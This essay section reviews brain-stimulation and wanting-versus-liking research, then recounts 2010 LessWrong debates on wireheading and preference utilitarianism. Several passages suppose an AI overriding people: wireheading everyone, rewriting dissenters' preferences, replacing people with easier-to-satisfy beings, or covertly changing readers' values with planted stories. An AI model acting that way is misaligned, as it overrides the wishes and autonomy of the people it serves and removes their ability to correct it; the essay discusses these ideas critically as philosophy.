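*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gave a rough map of how stimulating different parts of the brain affected rats' motivation. Of 76 electrodes placed across the middle and front of the brain, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it and the rest had no effect. Rats that got nothing for pressing the pedal soon settled at five presses an hour or fewer. Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, often pressed 5,000 times an hour, and the highest rate at any site was about 7,000, or nearly two a second.

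Olds also measured how strong a shock rats would endure to stimulate their brains. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to a second lever for three more. The experimenters raised the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for the brain current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

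Only some of these rats fit the familiar story of the rat that presses until it dies. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as their bodies allowed. One made more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, the site that had made the 1954 experiment famous, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24. Olds called this genuine satiation.

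There are also signs that a little current makes a rat want more, as the first chip did for Alexander. In Olds's 1956 account, a rat pressed about seven times after the experimenters cut the power, then went to sleep, and a single free shock started it pressing again. But this can't be the whole explanation, because rats also hurried towards current they only remembered. Hungry rats running a maze for the current took over 100 seconds on their first run of the first day and 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth, before they had received any shock that day.

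All these tests measure how hard an animal will work. *Hypermotivation*, on Pearce's site HedWeb, takes the rat's willingness to cross the grid as a sign that the current is "so overpoweringly delightful" that it outweighs the pain. But a craving without delight would also explain the crossing. The rat would run equally fast in either case, so more lever-pressing could not show which explanation is right.

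### What Robert Heath's patients reported

People with implanted electrodes can describe what the stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950, most of them from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* recounts his most notorious case, an attempt to make a 24-year-old man known as patient B-19 heterosexual. The man had epilepsy and depression, and he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part.

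Heath gave B-19 a button that stimulated several regions of his brain, and he soon concentrated on the septal one. He pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, 1,500 times on another occasion and 900 on a third. If the session of 1,500 was as long as the first, he pressed about once every seven seconds. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested each time someone took the device away. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) adds euphoria, relaxation and confidence. BLTC's page *Dr Robert Heath*, from wireheading.com, describes "almost overwhelming euphoria and elation".

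This appears to contradict Alexander. He could reply that B-19's case is poor evidence, because the patient was in custody and the doctor recording his feelings had a theory to prove. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". Those are good reasons to doubt that the euphoria was as strong as reported and, even more, that B-19 became heterosexual. They are weaker reasons to think that he felt no pleasure at all, since he also behaved as if he had something to lose.

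Heath's other patients give more support to the idea of wanting without liking. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) he reported on two of them and concluded that people will stimulate a region at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, HedWeb's extract from a book by José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. A built-in counter showed that he pressed the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another reason to press it.

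His experience seems to have been common. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* (2013), Heath reported in 1964 that septal stimulation had aroused 54 patients to varying degrees but had never brought any of them to orgasm. Arousal that builds without reaching orgasm sounds much like wanting. Most people also find arousal pleasant, at least for a while, so these reports suggest a mixture of wanting and liking in which the wanting was stronger.

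### How to measure liking in a rat

To separate wanting from liking in an animal, researchers needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard the animal worked. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, used facial expressions. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and they grimace at something bitter. Apes, monkeys, rats and mice have related expressions. A rat rhythmically sticks out its tongue and licks the sides of its mouth when it tastes sugar, and it gapes and shakes its head at a bitter taste. The experimenter puts the liquid straight into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to get it, and counts the expressions.

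Alexander mentioned "a highly technical rationale" for using lip-licking as a measure, and a reader asked him what it was. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, explain why such expressions are more than reflexes. A hungry rat makes more of them than a full one, and a rat that has learned to dislike a taste makes fewer, though the liquid is the same. The number of expressions also tracks how pleasant a taste is, whereas other measures, such as how much the animal eats or how fast it licks at a spout, track its motivation.

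The count still doesn't show that a rat feels anything. Berridge and Kringelbach put 'liking' in quotation marks when they mean the measurable reaction, and leave the marks off when they mean the conscious feeling. They think the two normally occur together in people, but they cite evidence that a person can have the reaction without noticing any pleasure. So a rat's expression is better evidence of pleasure than its lever-pressing, but it is still indirect.

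Many scientists had believed that dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, produced pleasure. Berridge's group tested this by blocking or depleting dopamine in rats. Drugs that block dopamine make rats less keen to seek food but don't change their facial expressions when they taste sugar. Destroying the nerve fibres that carry dopamine from the midbrain to the reward regions has the same effect. Rats with almost no dopamine will starve in front of food unless somebody feeds them, yet they react normally to the taste of sugar.

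Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues (2003) ran the opposite test, using mutant mice that clear dopamine slowly and so have about 70 per cent more of it between their nerve cells. These mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start sooner, learned in fewer trials, paused less and were harder to distract, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking than those of ordinary mice.

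These two results are the best support for Alexander's claim, although he didn't make the argument this way. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) reviews later work on self-stimulation, which convinced most researchers that dopamine neurons play a crucial role in it. If dopamine drives the lever-pressing, and extra dopamine increases wanting but not liking, then a rat can press thousands of times an hour without enjoying it. The inference isn't certain, because an electrode excites every kind of nerve fibre within reach, and some that don't release dopamine might carry pleasure.

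One of Alexander's readers asked why pleasure evolved if an urge is enough to make an animal act. Another suggested that pleasure teaches the animal which urges to have. Someone then argued that mice that make no dopamine learn badly. A third reader found an experiment in which such mice had learned a simple task, as they showed a day later when they were able to act. This suggests that the mice lacked motivation more than knowledge, though the reader who had brought up the mice still thought they hadn't learned that the task was worth doing.

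### The sites that increase liking

If dopamine doesn't produce liking, something else must. Peciña and Berridge injected tiny amounts of DAMGO, a drug that acts on the same mu-opioid receptors as morphine, at many points in the rat's nucleus accumbens, a structure low in the front of the brain. *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), a report from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, describes one site of about a cubic millimetre where the drug produced two to four times as many positive reactions to sugar as in neighbouring areas and reduced negative reactions to a bitter taste by 25 per cent. Researchers call such a site a hedonic hotspot, and they have found others, including one in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens.

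*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) describes a "coldspot" towards the back of the same region, where the same drug reduced liking reactions. At the remaining sites it left them unchanged. Yet wherever in the region the experimenters put the drug, rats ate two to eight times as much as normal. Opioids can therefore make an animal want more of something it likes less. Alexander's summary, which links dopamine to wanting and opioids to liking, doesn't allow for this.

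The experiment Alexander described came from the same laboratory. Smith and Berridge (2007), in *Opioid Limbic Circuit for Reward*, studied how the hotspots in the accumbens and the pallidum work together. According to the University of Michigan's press release, *Why “wanting” and “liking” something simultaneously is overwhelming* (2007), DAMGO in the accumbens hotspot made rats eat three times as much as normal and doubled their liking expressions for sugar. Some rats also received an opioid blocker in the pallidum hotspot. These rats showed no increase in liking but still ate three times as much as normal.

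Alexander wrote that the researchers could "knock out either circuit without affecting the other", but the 2007 experiment blocked only an increase in liking that the researchers had just created, and it didn't remove wanting. He said that without liking the rats would eat exactly as much as before and never lick their lips in satisfaction. In the experiment, they ate triple the usual amount and licked their lips as often as normal. His description of rats that enjoy food but won't seek it does fit the experiments on dopamine loss, so he seems to have merged two lines of research.

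He was also wrong about the MRI scans. Smith and Berridge used Fos mapping, which chemically treats brain tissue to reveal the cells that a drug has recently activated. It showed one looping circuit between the hotspots whenever liking increased, and a separate path from the accumbens to the hypothalamus that seemed to carry wanting.

Smith, Berridge and Wayne Aldridge took this further in 2011 by recording from individual nerve cells in the ventral pallidum. Their rats had learned that one signal, followed by a second, meant that sugar was coming. An opioid drug in the accumbens increased the rats' liking expressions and made cells fire more strongly in response to both the sugar and the second signal, which came just before the reward, when wanting is highest. A drug that boosts dopamine strengthened only the response to the second signal and did not change liking. Neither drug changed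 the response to the first signal, which gave the rat the most information about what was coming, so wanting and liking could both be separated from prediction.

| What the experimenters did | Wanting | Liking reactions to sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Removed nearly all of a rat's dopamine | Much lower | Normal |
| Bred mice with about 70 per cent more available dopamine | Higher | Normal |
| Injected an opioid into the accumbens hotspot | Eating tripled | Doubled |
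| Did the same and blocked opioids in the pallidum hotspot | Eating tripled | Normal |
| Injected an opioid into the accumbens coldspot | Eating at least doubled | Lower |

None of these experiments raised liking while leaving wanting unchanged. According to a passage Alexander quoted from Pearce's site, activating opioid receptors in the ventral pallidum "induces emotionally self-sufficient bliss", meaning pleasure that creates no further desire. But Smith and Berridge report that an opioid in either hotspot increases both liking and wanting for food. This counts against the hope that moving the wire a few millimetres would avoid the rat's compulsion. Pearce was more careful in a 2011 comment on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, where he called this activation only "the closest recipe we have for pure bliss without desire". He added that remifentanil, a powerful drug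 that acts on the same receptors throughout the body, makes people feel bad.

Smith, Mahler and colleagues point out in *Hedonic Hotspots* that a site that can increase pleasure may not be necessary for ordinary pleasure. In a 2018 experiment, for example, reported in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, researchers injected rats' accumbens hotspot with anandamide, a substance the brain makes that acts much like cannabis. Liking reactions rose by 28 per cent on average. The increase depended on the brain's own opioids, since adding naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, abolished it. The same dose of naloxone on its own left the rats' normal liking reactions unchanged.

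### Drugs in people, and the trouble with music

"Rats! The neuroscientists were studying rats", one reader of Alexander's post complained. Another wondered why nobody gave people a drug that acts on only the wanting system or only the liking system and asked them how they felt, though he noted that opiates also release dopamine. Researchers had done a good deal of this with drugs that block or deplete dopamine, and Muehlhauser cited human drug studies in 2011 when he based an argument about AI goals on the distinction between wanting and liking.

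In 1997 Lisa Brauer and Harriet de Wit gave volunteers a dopamine blocker, pimozide, and found that even a high dose didn't prevent the euphoria from amphetamine. Marco Leyton and colleagues (2005) gave cocaine users a drink that lowers the brain's supply of dopamine. The users reported less craving for cocaine but as much euphoria when they took it. Berridge's theory predicts both results. However, the cocaine users kept taking as much as before, so what people say they want can also differ from what they choose.

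The evidence for the opioid half of the theory is more mixed. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people the opioid blocker naloxone and showed them erotic pictures and symbols of rewards such as money. Naloxone reduced the pleasure of the pictures more than that of the symbols. It also reduced activity in the brain's reward regions when a picture appeared, but not while people waited for it. This agrees with the rat experiments. But in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, a clinical trial from 2021, naltrexone, which blocks the same receptors, reduced people's wanting of rewards but not their liking. Amisulpride, a dopamine blocker, had no robust effect on either. The wrong dose might explain the missing effects, but it wouldn't explain why naltrexone clearly reduced wanting,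 where the simple scheme predicts no effect.

Music is the hardest case for the claim that dopamine affects wanting but not liking. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) played music to 27 people in three sessions. The listeners took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, in one session, risperidone, which blocks dopamine, in another, and a placebo in the third. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which pill was given in which session. People enjoyed the music more and were more motivated to have it with levodopa, and less so on both counts with risperidone. If dopamine affected only wanting, their enjoyment should not have changed.

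A defender of the distinction has a few replies. Risperidone also blocks serotonin, though that objection doesn't apply to levodopa. Much of the pleasure of music comes from waiting for a phrase to resolve, so a drug that sharpens anticipation might make the whole experience better. And the listeners were rating conscious enjoyment, which Berridge and Kringelbach distinguish from the basic reaction they measure in rats by tongue movements. Each reply is plausible, but a defender who relies on them still has to accept that dopamine can change how much people say they enjoy something. This matters to the wireheading debate because its participants cared about felt enjoyment rather than the basic reaction.

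The distinction between wanting and liking has held up for decades. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction is a disorder of wanting, and they defended the idea again in 2025 in a review of three decades of evidence. The distinction became common knowledge on the forums, and Pearce accepted it too. The idea that each process has its own chemical has held up less well. Opioids increase wanting at more places in the accumbens than they increase liking, and dopamine's role in human enjoyment is still unsettled.

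### A wire aimed at liking

Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that the classic "pleasure electrodes" may not produce pleasure, and according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, written by researchers in the field, they may only cause craving. The uncertainty matters because some patients have reported feeling well while the current was on.

Several surgeons have stimulated the septal area to relieve severe pain. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* (2021) describes six patients whom Gol treated in 1967. One man with cancer in his spine and hip was comfortable and felt no pain while the current ran, and the others had partial relief. Schvarcz later helped 12 of 19 patients to some extent, and found that a stronger current brought well-being and relaxation. Another surgeon reported flushing and nausea. Pain relief isn't evidence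 of a pleasure centre, since anyone in agony would welcome a current that merely dulled the pain. The relaxation Schvarcz reported is harder to explain as craving.

*Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* (2020) describes two patients who were more emphatic about stimulation of the amygdala, a region deep in the side of the brain involved in emotion. One laughed that he "could do this all day". At one setting he saw a green pasture and felt mist and fresh air. He called it beautiful and said several times how badly he wanted to be there. The other felt some euphoria and was happier than he had been since his monitoring in hospital began. The first man's remarks express both wanting and liking, but a count of button presses would have recorded only the wanting.

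Current electrodes can probably produce some pleasure in some people, along with a good deal of desire. Nobody has shown that they produce anything close to the lasting, intense bliss assumed in the moral argument. The rats' compulsive lever-pressing, which made wireheading famous, is poor evidence of such bliss.

A reader of Dave92F1's *On Wireheading* (2025) thought a better device could be built by placing electrodes in several hotspots at once, or one in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, where he said the brain encodes pleasure. He also cited reports that stimulating the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, has produced bliss. The difficulty with the orbitofrontal proposal is that scans show which sites are active during pleasure, not which sites cause it, a distinction Muehlhauser had drawn in *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2011). Berridge and Kringelbach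 add that the part of the orbitofrontal cortex that tracks pleasure most closely lies nearer the middle of that region, and that the medial part seems to track what rewards are worth.

The hotspots are better candidates, because experimenters have increased liking by acting on them. But they did it in rats and with drugs, and the human hotspots on Berridge and Kringelbach's maps are extrapolations from the rat brain. The larger difficulty is that a drug like DAMGO acts only on cells with the right receptors, and mostly quietens them, while a current excites whatever is nearby. Size might be less of an obstacle, since Olds estimated that his electrodes fired cells at least half a millimetre from the tip, about the radius of a hotspot. A device aimed at liking might have to deliver chemicals or alter particular cells instead of being a wire. If it worked as the opioid injections do, it would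 also increase wanting, at least for whatever the person was enjoying at the time.

None of this rules out such a device. One of Alexander's readers thought the post was right about the wireheading of 2010 but irrelevant to the technology of fifty years later, which might produce love, insight or tranquillity on demand. Another said the title was misleading because the question had always been about stimulating liking. Alexander had partly conceded this, warning that anyone who pursued liking too single-mindedly would end up with wireheading again, with the electrode in a different place.

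Alexander's readers also disagreed about whether wanting or liking matters when the two differ. One had read a fair amount of happiness research and gathered that it recommends long walks, giving to charity and fewer stressful ambitions. She said she would probably like such a life but didn't want it, and would rather have what she wanted. Another reader had studied the same research and taken up the walks and the generosity. He said he was in constant bliss and in a constant struggle not to want other things. Alexander closed his post by asking which kind of good a friendly AI should respect. Kaj Sotala and others drew on the distinction between wanting and liking when LessWrong users argued over permanent bliss in the following weeks.

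## January and February 2010: Should a friendly AI give everyone permanent bliss?

On 25 January 2010, a LessWrong user called denisbider complained in a post titled *Welcome to Heaven* that people who discussed friendly AI shied away from wireheading. They said it clearly wasn't what we want, usually without explaining why, and he didn't think this was clear at all. The post drew 246 comments over several years. He assumed that the bliss would be real. The experiments on wanting and liking cast doubt on that for electrodes, but not necessarily for whatever a superintelligence might use. His argument has five steps.

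1. The good we get from exploring and creating is the enjoyment that comes with them, and this enjoyment is a state of mind.
2. A friendly AI that could rewire brains could produce any such enjoyment directly, with no exploring or creating.
3. The best outcome is the one with the greatest total enjoyment, added up over all beings, including beings the AI could create.
4. Stimulating a brain directly, or whatever a being has in place of a brain, is the cheapest way to produce enjoyment.
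5. The AI should therefore use all available resources to support as many beings as possible, and keep every one of them in permanent bliss.

He also tried to explain why the conclusion repels people. In our world, people who give up exploring and creating in exchange for pleasure lose control of their surroundings and suffer for it, so we have good reason to distrust pleasure. He thought that once an AI looked after everybody, this danger would disappear and the distrust would be only a habit. He saw little difference between the result and the Christian heaven, where a great many people want to go.

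In denisbider's view, the AI should not accommodate anyone who still objected, because giving dissenters a world to play in would use resources that could keep more creatures blissful. The AI could instead change their preferences so that they wanted the bliss. This last suggestion fits oddly with the rest of the argument. If only enjoyment counts, the AI has no need to change anyone's preferences, because a dissenter's objection matters only as a brief discomfort. In suggesting the change, denisbider seems to have felt that preferences count for something.

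### Where the large total comes from

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has 10,000 units of resources and 1,000 people to look after. An active life takes 10 units and yields 50 points of pleasure, while a life of permanent stimulation takes 1 unit and yields 100. If the AI leaves people as they are, total pleasure is 1,000 × 50 = 50,000. If it stimulates all of them, the total is 100,000 and it has 9,000 units left, enough to create 9,000 more blissful beings and bring the total to 1,000,000. Most of the gain, 900,000 of 950,000 points, goes to beings who don't yet exist.

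If the AI can produce enjoyment directly, it could raise the 1,000 people to 100 points each while they kept exploring. They would then be as happy as wireheads, and the only advantage of wireheading them would be the resources it saved for new beings. A hedonist who sees no duty to create more beings therefore has no reason in this case to prefer wireheading.

Some readers objected to this step. denisbider had appealed to "shut up and multiply", a LessWrong slogan for trusting arithmetic over gut feeling, and one reader asked since when it had meant multiplying utility by the number of beings. Another pointed out that the conclusion follows only for an altruist who values nothing except pleasure, adds it up across everyone, and treats creating a being as equal and opposite to ending one. Someone replied that averaging instead might not help, because the highest average could come from a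 single extremely happy being, which probably wouldn't be human.

Maximizing total utility wouldn't favor humans either. A reader asked why the AI would bother with them, since their brains contain a lot of circuitry for being unhappy and it would do better to build simple new beings that are easy to please. The reader thought this as unfriendly as covering the galaxy with smiles. At least one person on LessWrong accepted this consequence of the view, replying, "Who cares about humans exactly? I care about utility."

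One reader suspected that a being which only enjoyed, and never learned or reasoned, might not be sentient. Another replied that feeling joy is all that sentience means. The first then mentioned people who drive a dull stretch of motorway and can't remember it afterwards, apparently to suggest that unvarying experience fades into none. The example is weak, because people can forget a drive they did experience. But the doubt is a fair one to raise about step 4, because the more an AI strips out of a mind to save resources, the less sure anybody can be that what remains feels enjoyment.

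### Counting preferences instead

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, told denisbider that most utilitarians on LessWrong counted preferences rather than pleasure, which changes the sum. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people want active lives in the real world and 100 want to be wireheaded, and each person counts as +1 if they get what they want and −1 if they don't.

| What the AI does | Score by the wishes people have today | Score by the wishes people have afterwards |
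|---|---|---|
| Gives each person the life they asked for | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Wires everyone and leaves their wishes alone | −800 | −800 |
| Wires everyone and makes the 900 approve | −800 | +1,000 |
| Does the same and creates 9,000 beings who want only bliss | −800 | +10,000 |

People's current preferences favour letting everyone choose for themselves, but their later preferences would favour denisbider's plan by a wide margin. Preference utilitarianism therefore rules out the plan only if it also has a rule about whose preferences count, and when.

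Dai had discussed this problem ten days earlier in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010). He began with a question that the user DanielLC had asked on a utilitarian forum in 2007: if the aim is to make people's preferences match the universe, wouldn't it be much easier to change the preferences? Dai considered three rules an AI might use to score a possible history of the world, *w*.

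- U(*w*) adds up how good *w* is according to everyone who exists at any time in *w*. An AI using this rule might kill everyone now alive and replace them with people who are easier to satisfy.
- U′(*w*) counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision. This removes the reason to replace them.
- U″(*w*) counts only the people who existed at one fixed moment, T₀.

The second rule, U′, turns into the third, U″. Suppose that in 2050 nearly everyone hates wireheading, but the AI foresees that most people will like it by 2100. If the AI keeps following U′, it will serve the preferences of the people alive in 2100, which the people it serves in 2050 would consider a bad result. It therefore rewrites its goal to serve the 2050 preferences for ever, which is U″. The AI is now consistent, but the preferences of whoever happened to be alive on one date decide the whole future, which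 Dai thought few utilitarians would want.

Some commenters minded this less than he did, since people alive today care about their descendants and an AI serving them would take that into account. But it would do so only to the extent, and in the way, that they care. Dai found another approach in Robin Hanson's moral philosophy, which is to include everybody, even people who could exist but never will. He asked whether the AI should then give equal weight to every logically possible utility function. A reader pointed out that it couldn't, because every function *u* has an opposite −*u*, and *u*(*w*) + (−*u*(*w*)) = 0 for every world *w*, so all possible worlds would score the same.

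The same difficulty exists without any AI. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, a paper for the World Congress of Philosophy, Rønnow-Rasmussen says that deciding which preferences to leave out is a well-known problem for preference utilitarianism. He sets out three general positions on preferences that people used to have, and he thinks each one creates new problems.

In the *Welcome to Heaven* thread, denisbider defended his plan by appealing to possible creatures that don't exist. He said they vastly outnumber actual ones, and he found it hard to imagine one that would rather not exist than exist in amazing pleasure. Dai mentioned an argument by Yudkowsky against counting them, which denisbider understood to be that everyone possible already exists somewhere in an infinite universe. Denisbider replied that by the same reasoning we could torture everybody within reach, because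 identical copies would be safe elsewhere. That is a good reply, but it doesn't address Dai's other question of how much weight each possible creature should get. Many possible creatures would also hate a universe of bliss, and denisbider gave no reason for the AI to consider only the ones that would like it.

### Is pain bad because we mind it?

Benthamite, the reader who had corrected Alexander on "utility" earlier that month, objected that nearly all of denisbider's opponents assumed that what is valuable is whatever we value. He had never seen anyone on the forum defend this assumption. He imagined a person whose brain is wired to value states of horrible agony, and argued that this would be no reason to think the agony good. In his view, pain is bad because of how it feels, whatever attitude anyone takes to it.

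This case is awkward for people who hold that only satisfying preferences matters, since they have to approve of the agony. They can question whether the case is possible as Benthamite described it. Patients on morphine sometimes report that a pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and if pain nobody minds isn't bad, then the harm comes from minding it. But in Benthamite's example the feeling itself is horrible, and most people will agree with him that it is bad. They can do so without becoming hedonists, because someone can think agony is bad regardless of how the person feeling it regards it, and also think it bad to be deceived or to stop learning. His example shows that feelings matter in their own right, which Yudkowsky had never denied.

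Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, was similarly torn. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006, expanded 2013), he reports strong intuitions on both sides and explores a compromise that gives a brain's pleasure and pain systems more weight than the other systems that can override them. He ultimately leans towards counting idealized preferences.

About three years after the original post, a user called Raoul589 took up Benthamite's side. If our goals are the basis of morality, he asked, would paperclips become valuable once somebody built a machine that wanted them, or once such machines outnumbered people? His opponent answered that they would be valuable to the machine. He saw no standard above both parties, and thought two beings with incompatible goals were to some extent evil to each other. Another reader thought the answer depended on how words work. Suppose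 your favourite colour is red, your language has no word for it, and you call it "xylbiz". If you later come to prefer purple, red things are still xylbiz. In the same way, "valuable" would still refer to what we care about now, however many machines wanted something else.

Raoul589 also doubted that his opponents valued exploration as they claimed. He argued that they had only the feeling of their brains saying "yay" to it to go on, and asked why they shouldn't alter their brains to say "yay" as much as possible. TheOtherDave replied that if he were about to fall off a cliff, he would prefer that Raoul589 satisfy his wish to help by pulling him back, rather than by altering his own brain to believe he had done so. The example works because it puts the reader in the place of the person falling, who gains nothing from a helper who only cares about having the right feeling.

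TheOtherDave then conceded more than most critics of wireheading would have. If machines could do everything worth doing at least as well as he could, so that nothing he did made any difference, he thought he might as well be a wirehead. This is more or less the world that denisbider had described. Another user, lavalamp, had objected that wireheads abandon their friends and consume resources. When TheOtherDave asked whether that was his real reason, lavalamp thought about it and agreed that a strong enough social argument for wireheading would change his mind, though reluctantly. Both objected in large part because of what a wirehead fails to do for other people, and a superintelligence might make that objection obsolete.

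### How do you know, when you haven't tried it?

Dai accepted that preferences count, but he didn't think this settled the matter for people who said they didn't want to be wireheads. He questioned how they could know, since they had never tried it. An AI trying to work out what they would want if they were better informed might conclude that they would favour wireheading.

Paul Crowley answered that he expected the experience to be as good as possible, with no drawback, but that he wanted to go on being "someone who thinks things and does stuff", even if that made him somewhat less happy. Dai replied that Crowley didn't yet know how good "as good as possible" was. Dai argued that Crowley presumably wouldn't accept a year of torture in exchange for a year of thinking and doing. Somebody who had never felt much pain might mistakenly agree to that bargain, and Crowley might be making the same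 mistake about pleasure.

This seems to me the best argument for wireheading in the exchange, because it is compatible with everything Crowley said about his values. He can be right that he values an active life for itself and still be wrong about how much happiness he would give up for it. Nobody has felt the pleasure in question, so nobody is well placed to judge how much of it they would give up.

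Other replies to Dai were less successful. One reader said he avoided wireheading, like heroin, because trying it would greatly and irreversibly change what he wanted. Dai replied that he wasn't suggesting anyone try it, because an AI could get the information without that risk. Another reader, uninverted, said, "But I don't want to be a really big integer!", meaning that a wirehead's whole mental life amounts to a high reading on one scale. Dai pointed out that someone in permanent, artificially induced agony would then be a very large negative integer, and asked whether uninverted was indifferent between the two. He wasn't, and he later admitted that he would feel worse about killing a wirehead than about tilting an abacus.

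### Sotala's reply and the anti-wirehead

Kaj Sotala, another regular contributor, answered on 26 January with a post called *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*. He drew on the recent argument that wanting and liking are separate, so pleasure doesn't have to make anyone want more of it. An engineer could build a wirehead who wanted nothing else, one who didn't care whether the current continued, or one who enjoyed every minute and wanted it to stop. Whether you would want it afterwards depends on the procedure, and Sotala concluded that the answer has no bearing on whether the procedure is a good thing to do to you.

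He illustrated this with "anti-wireheading", a thought experiment in which surgeons rewire someone to feel excruciating pain and to compulsively seek it again if it ever stops. Nobody would say the surgeons had helped this person discover what they really wanted. The operation changed the person's preferences, and the earlier ones weren't an error. A reader of Dai's post on time inconsistency described a similar case from life. A friend who used to take heroin remembered noticing that he was failing out of school and slowly dying, and not minding as long as there was more heroin.

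Sotala's anti-wirehead closely resembles Benthamite's person who values agony, but the two cases served opposite sides. Benthamite used his to show that preferring something doesn't make it good, while Sotala used his to show that approving of an operation afterwards doesn't justify it. A hedonist can fully accept Sotala's point and say that anti-wireheading is wrong because it hurts. Sotala's case therefore defeats the argument that wireheading is justified because wireheads would be glad of it afterwards, but not the argument that it is justified because they would feel wonderful.

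The first of these was not Dai's argument. He had said that an AI might tell us what we would prefer *if we knew what wireheading felt like*, and gave an example. Suppose you have two flavours of ice cream and don't know how either tastes. You choose the red one because you like red. An AI predicts that you would choose the blue one if you knew the tastes. Wouldn't you switch?

Sotala said he would, because he had wanted ice cream that tasted good all along, and the AI had told him how to get it. But if he had wanted the best ice cream *that wasn't blue*, the news would have made no difference. He thought many people's wish for a good life had a similar condition, that the enjoyment shouldn't come from wireheading. He also thought that adding a memory of the experience to someone's mind wouldn't change their preferences unless the AI added emotional associations too, which would again mean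 altering their preferences. Dai replied that knowing wireheading is the best feeling possible is not the same as knowing how good it feels. Sotala partly agreed. He doubted that exact information would sway many people, but he allowed that it might sway some, and that the AI would be right to tell them. Dai thought this settled most of their disagreement, and at his request Sotala corrected the post's account of Dai's argument.

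A commenter called the condition "neurotic" because wireheading has no sharp boundary. If your mind were improved in a long series of steps, the commenter argued, you would welcome the early ones and find each next step desirable, until you were just short of total wireheading and could see that it was the way to be. The commenter concluded that refusing at the start was only prejudice, and that the AI would be right to cure it, just as it would be right to treat depression.

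The problem with this argument is that small steps can also lead to the anti-wirehead. If each step makes you feel a little more pain and want it a little more, you will approve of every step once you have taken it. Your approval is therefore evidence only if the steps inform you without changing your values, and in that case you may well stop before the end. Sotala said that his main objection was to "simply being and not doing anything else". He said he would have a much smaller problem with being close to maximally happy nearly all the time if he were still motivated to do many different things. This is close to Pearce's gradients of bliss.

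Sotala left open why an AI that may consult the person you would be with more knowledge and intelligence may not also consult the person you would be after some other change to your brain. The obvious test is whether you consent now, but he saw that this too was full of pitfalls. A few days later, in comments on another of Dai's posts, someone asked the same question about an unfriendly AI that plants a moving story online to change a reader's values. One reply was that the AI does wrong if it deceives the reader, or if it steers the reader to an end that almost none of their possible future selves, reached by other arguments and experiences, would approve. By that test, rewriting dissenters so that they accept permanent bliss is plainly wrong, while telling them truthfully how good it feels is not.

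### Complex values and a simple future

By 30 January Dai had published *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). He accepted Yudkowsky's claim that humans have many values that don't reduce to one another, but questioned whether an AI that inherited all of them would necessarily create a rich and varied future.

He asked readers to imagine an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus one that outweighs them by orders of magnitude, a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium. As long as the alien can't do this, it lives much as we do. If a superintelligence acted on the alien's values, the universe would become simple, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

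We may be more like the alien than we think, because most human values stop benefiting from more resources at some point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has nine complex values such as friendship, art and adventure, each worth up to 100 points and each fully satisfied by the resources of one galaxy. A tenth value, pleasure, is worth 1 point per galaxy without limit. With ten galaxies, the best plan uses nine for the complex values and one for pleasure. With 100 billion galaxies, it still uses nine for the complex values and fills the other 99,999,999,991 with whatever gives the most pleasure.

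An AI with pleasure as its only value would score 100 billion, and one with all ten values would score 891 points more, a gain of less than one part in a hundred million. Dai therefore suggested that if only a few human values grow with resources, an AI with just those values could give us almost everything we desire, and its designers might write them in by hand without extracting all the others.

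The 891 points missing from "almost everything" in the example are friendship, art and adventure. Someone who recoils from that result may not value pleasure without limit, or may hold that the other goods multiply the value of pleasure instead of adding to it. Dai acknowledged that the argument assumes addition, but he didn't know whether we value pleasure without limit. When Crowley wondered whether the value he put on happiness approached a maximum, Dai called this quite possible and said his big question was whether any of our values grows with the size of the universe.

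A commenter addressed as Tim objected that a universe of orgasmium wouldn't be simple, because filling it would require traveling between stars, mastering nuclear fusion and defeating any rival civilization. The others answered that complexity here means the length of the shortest description, and that few people value complicated machinery for itself, while they do value minds and the lives those minds share.

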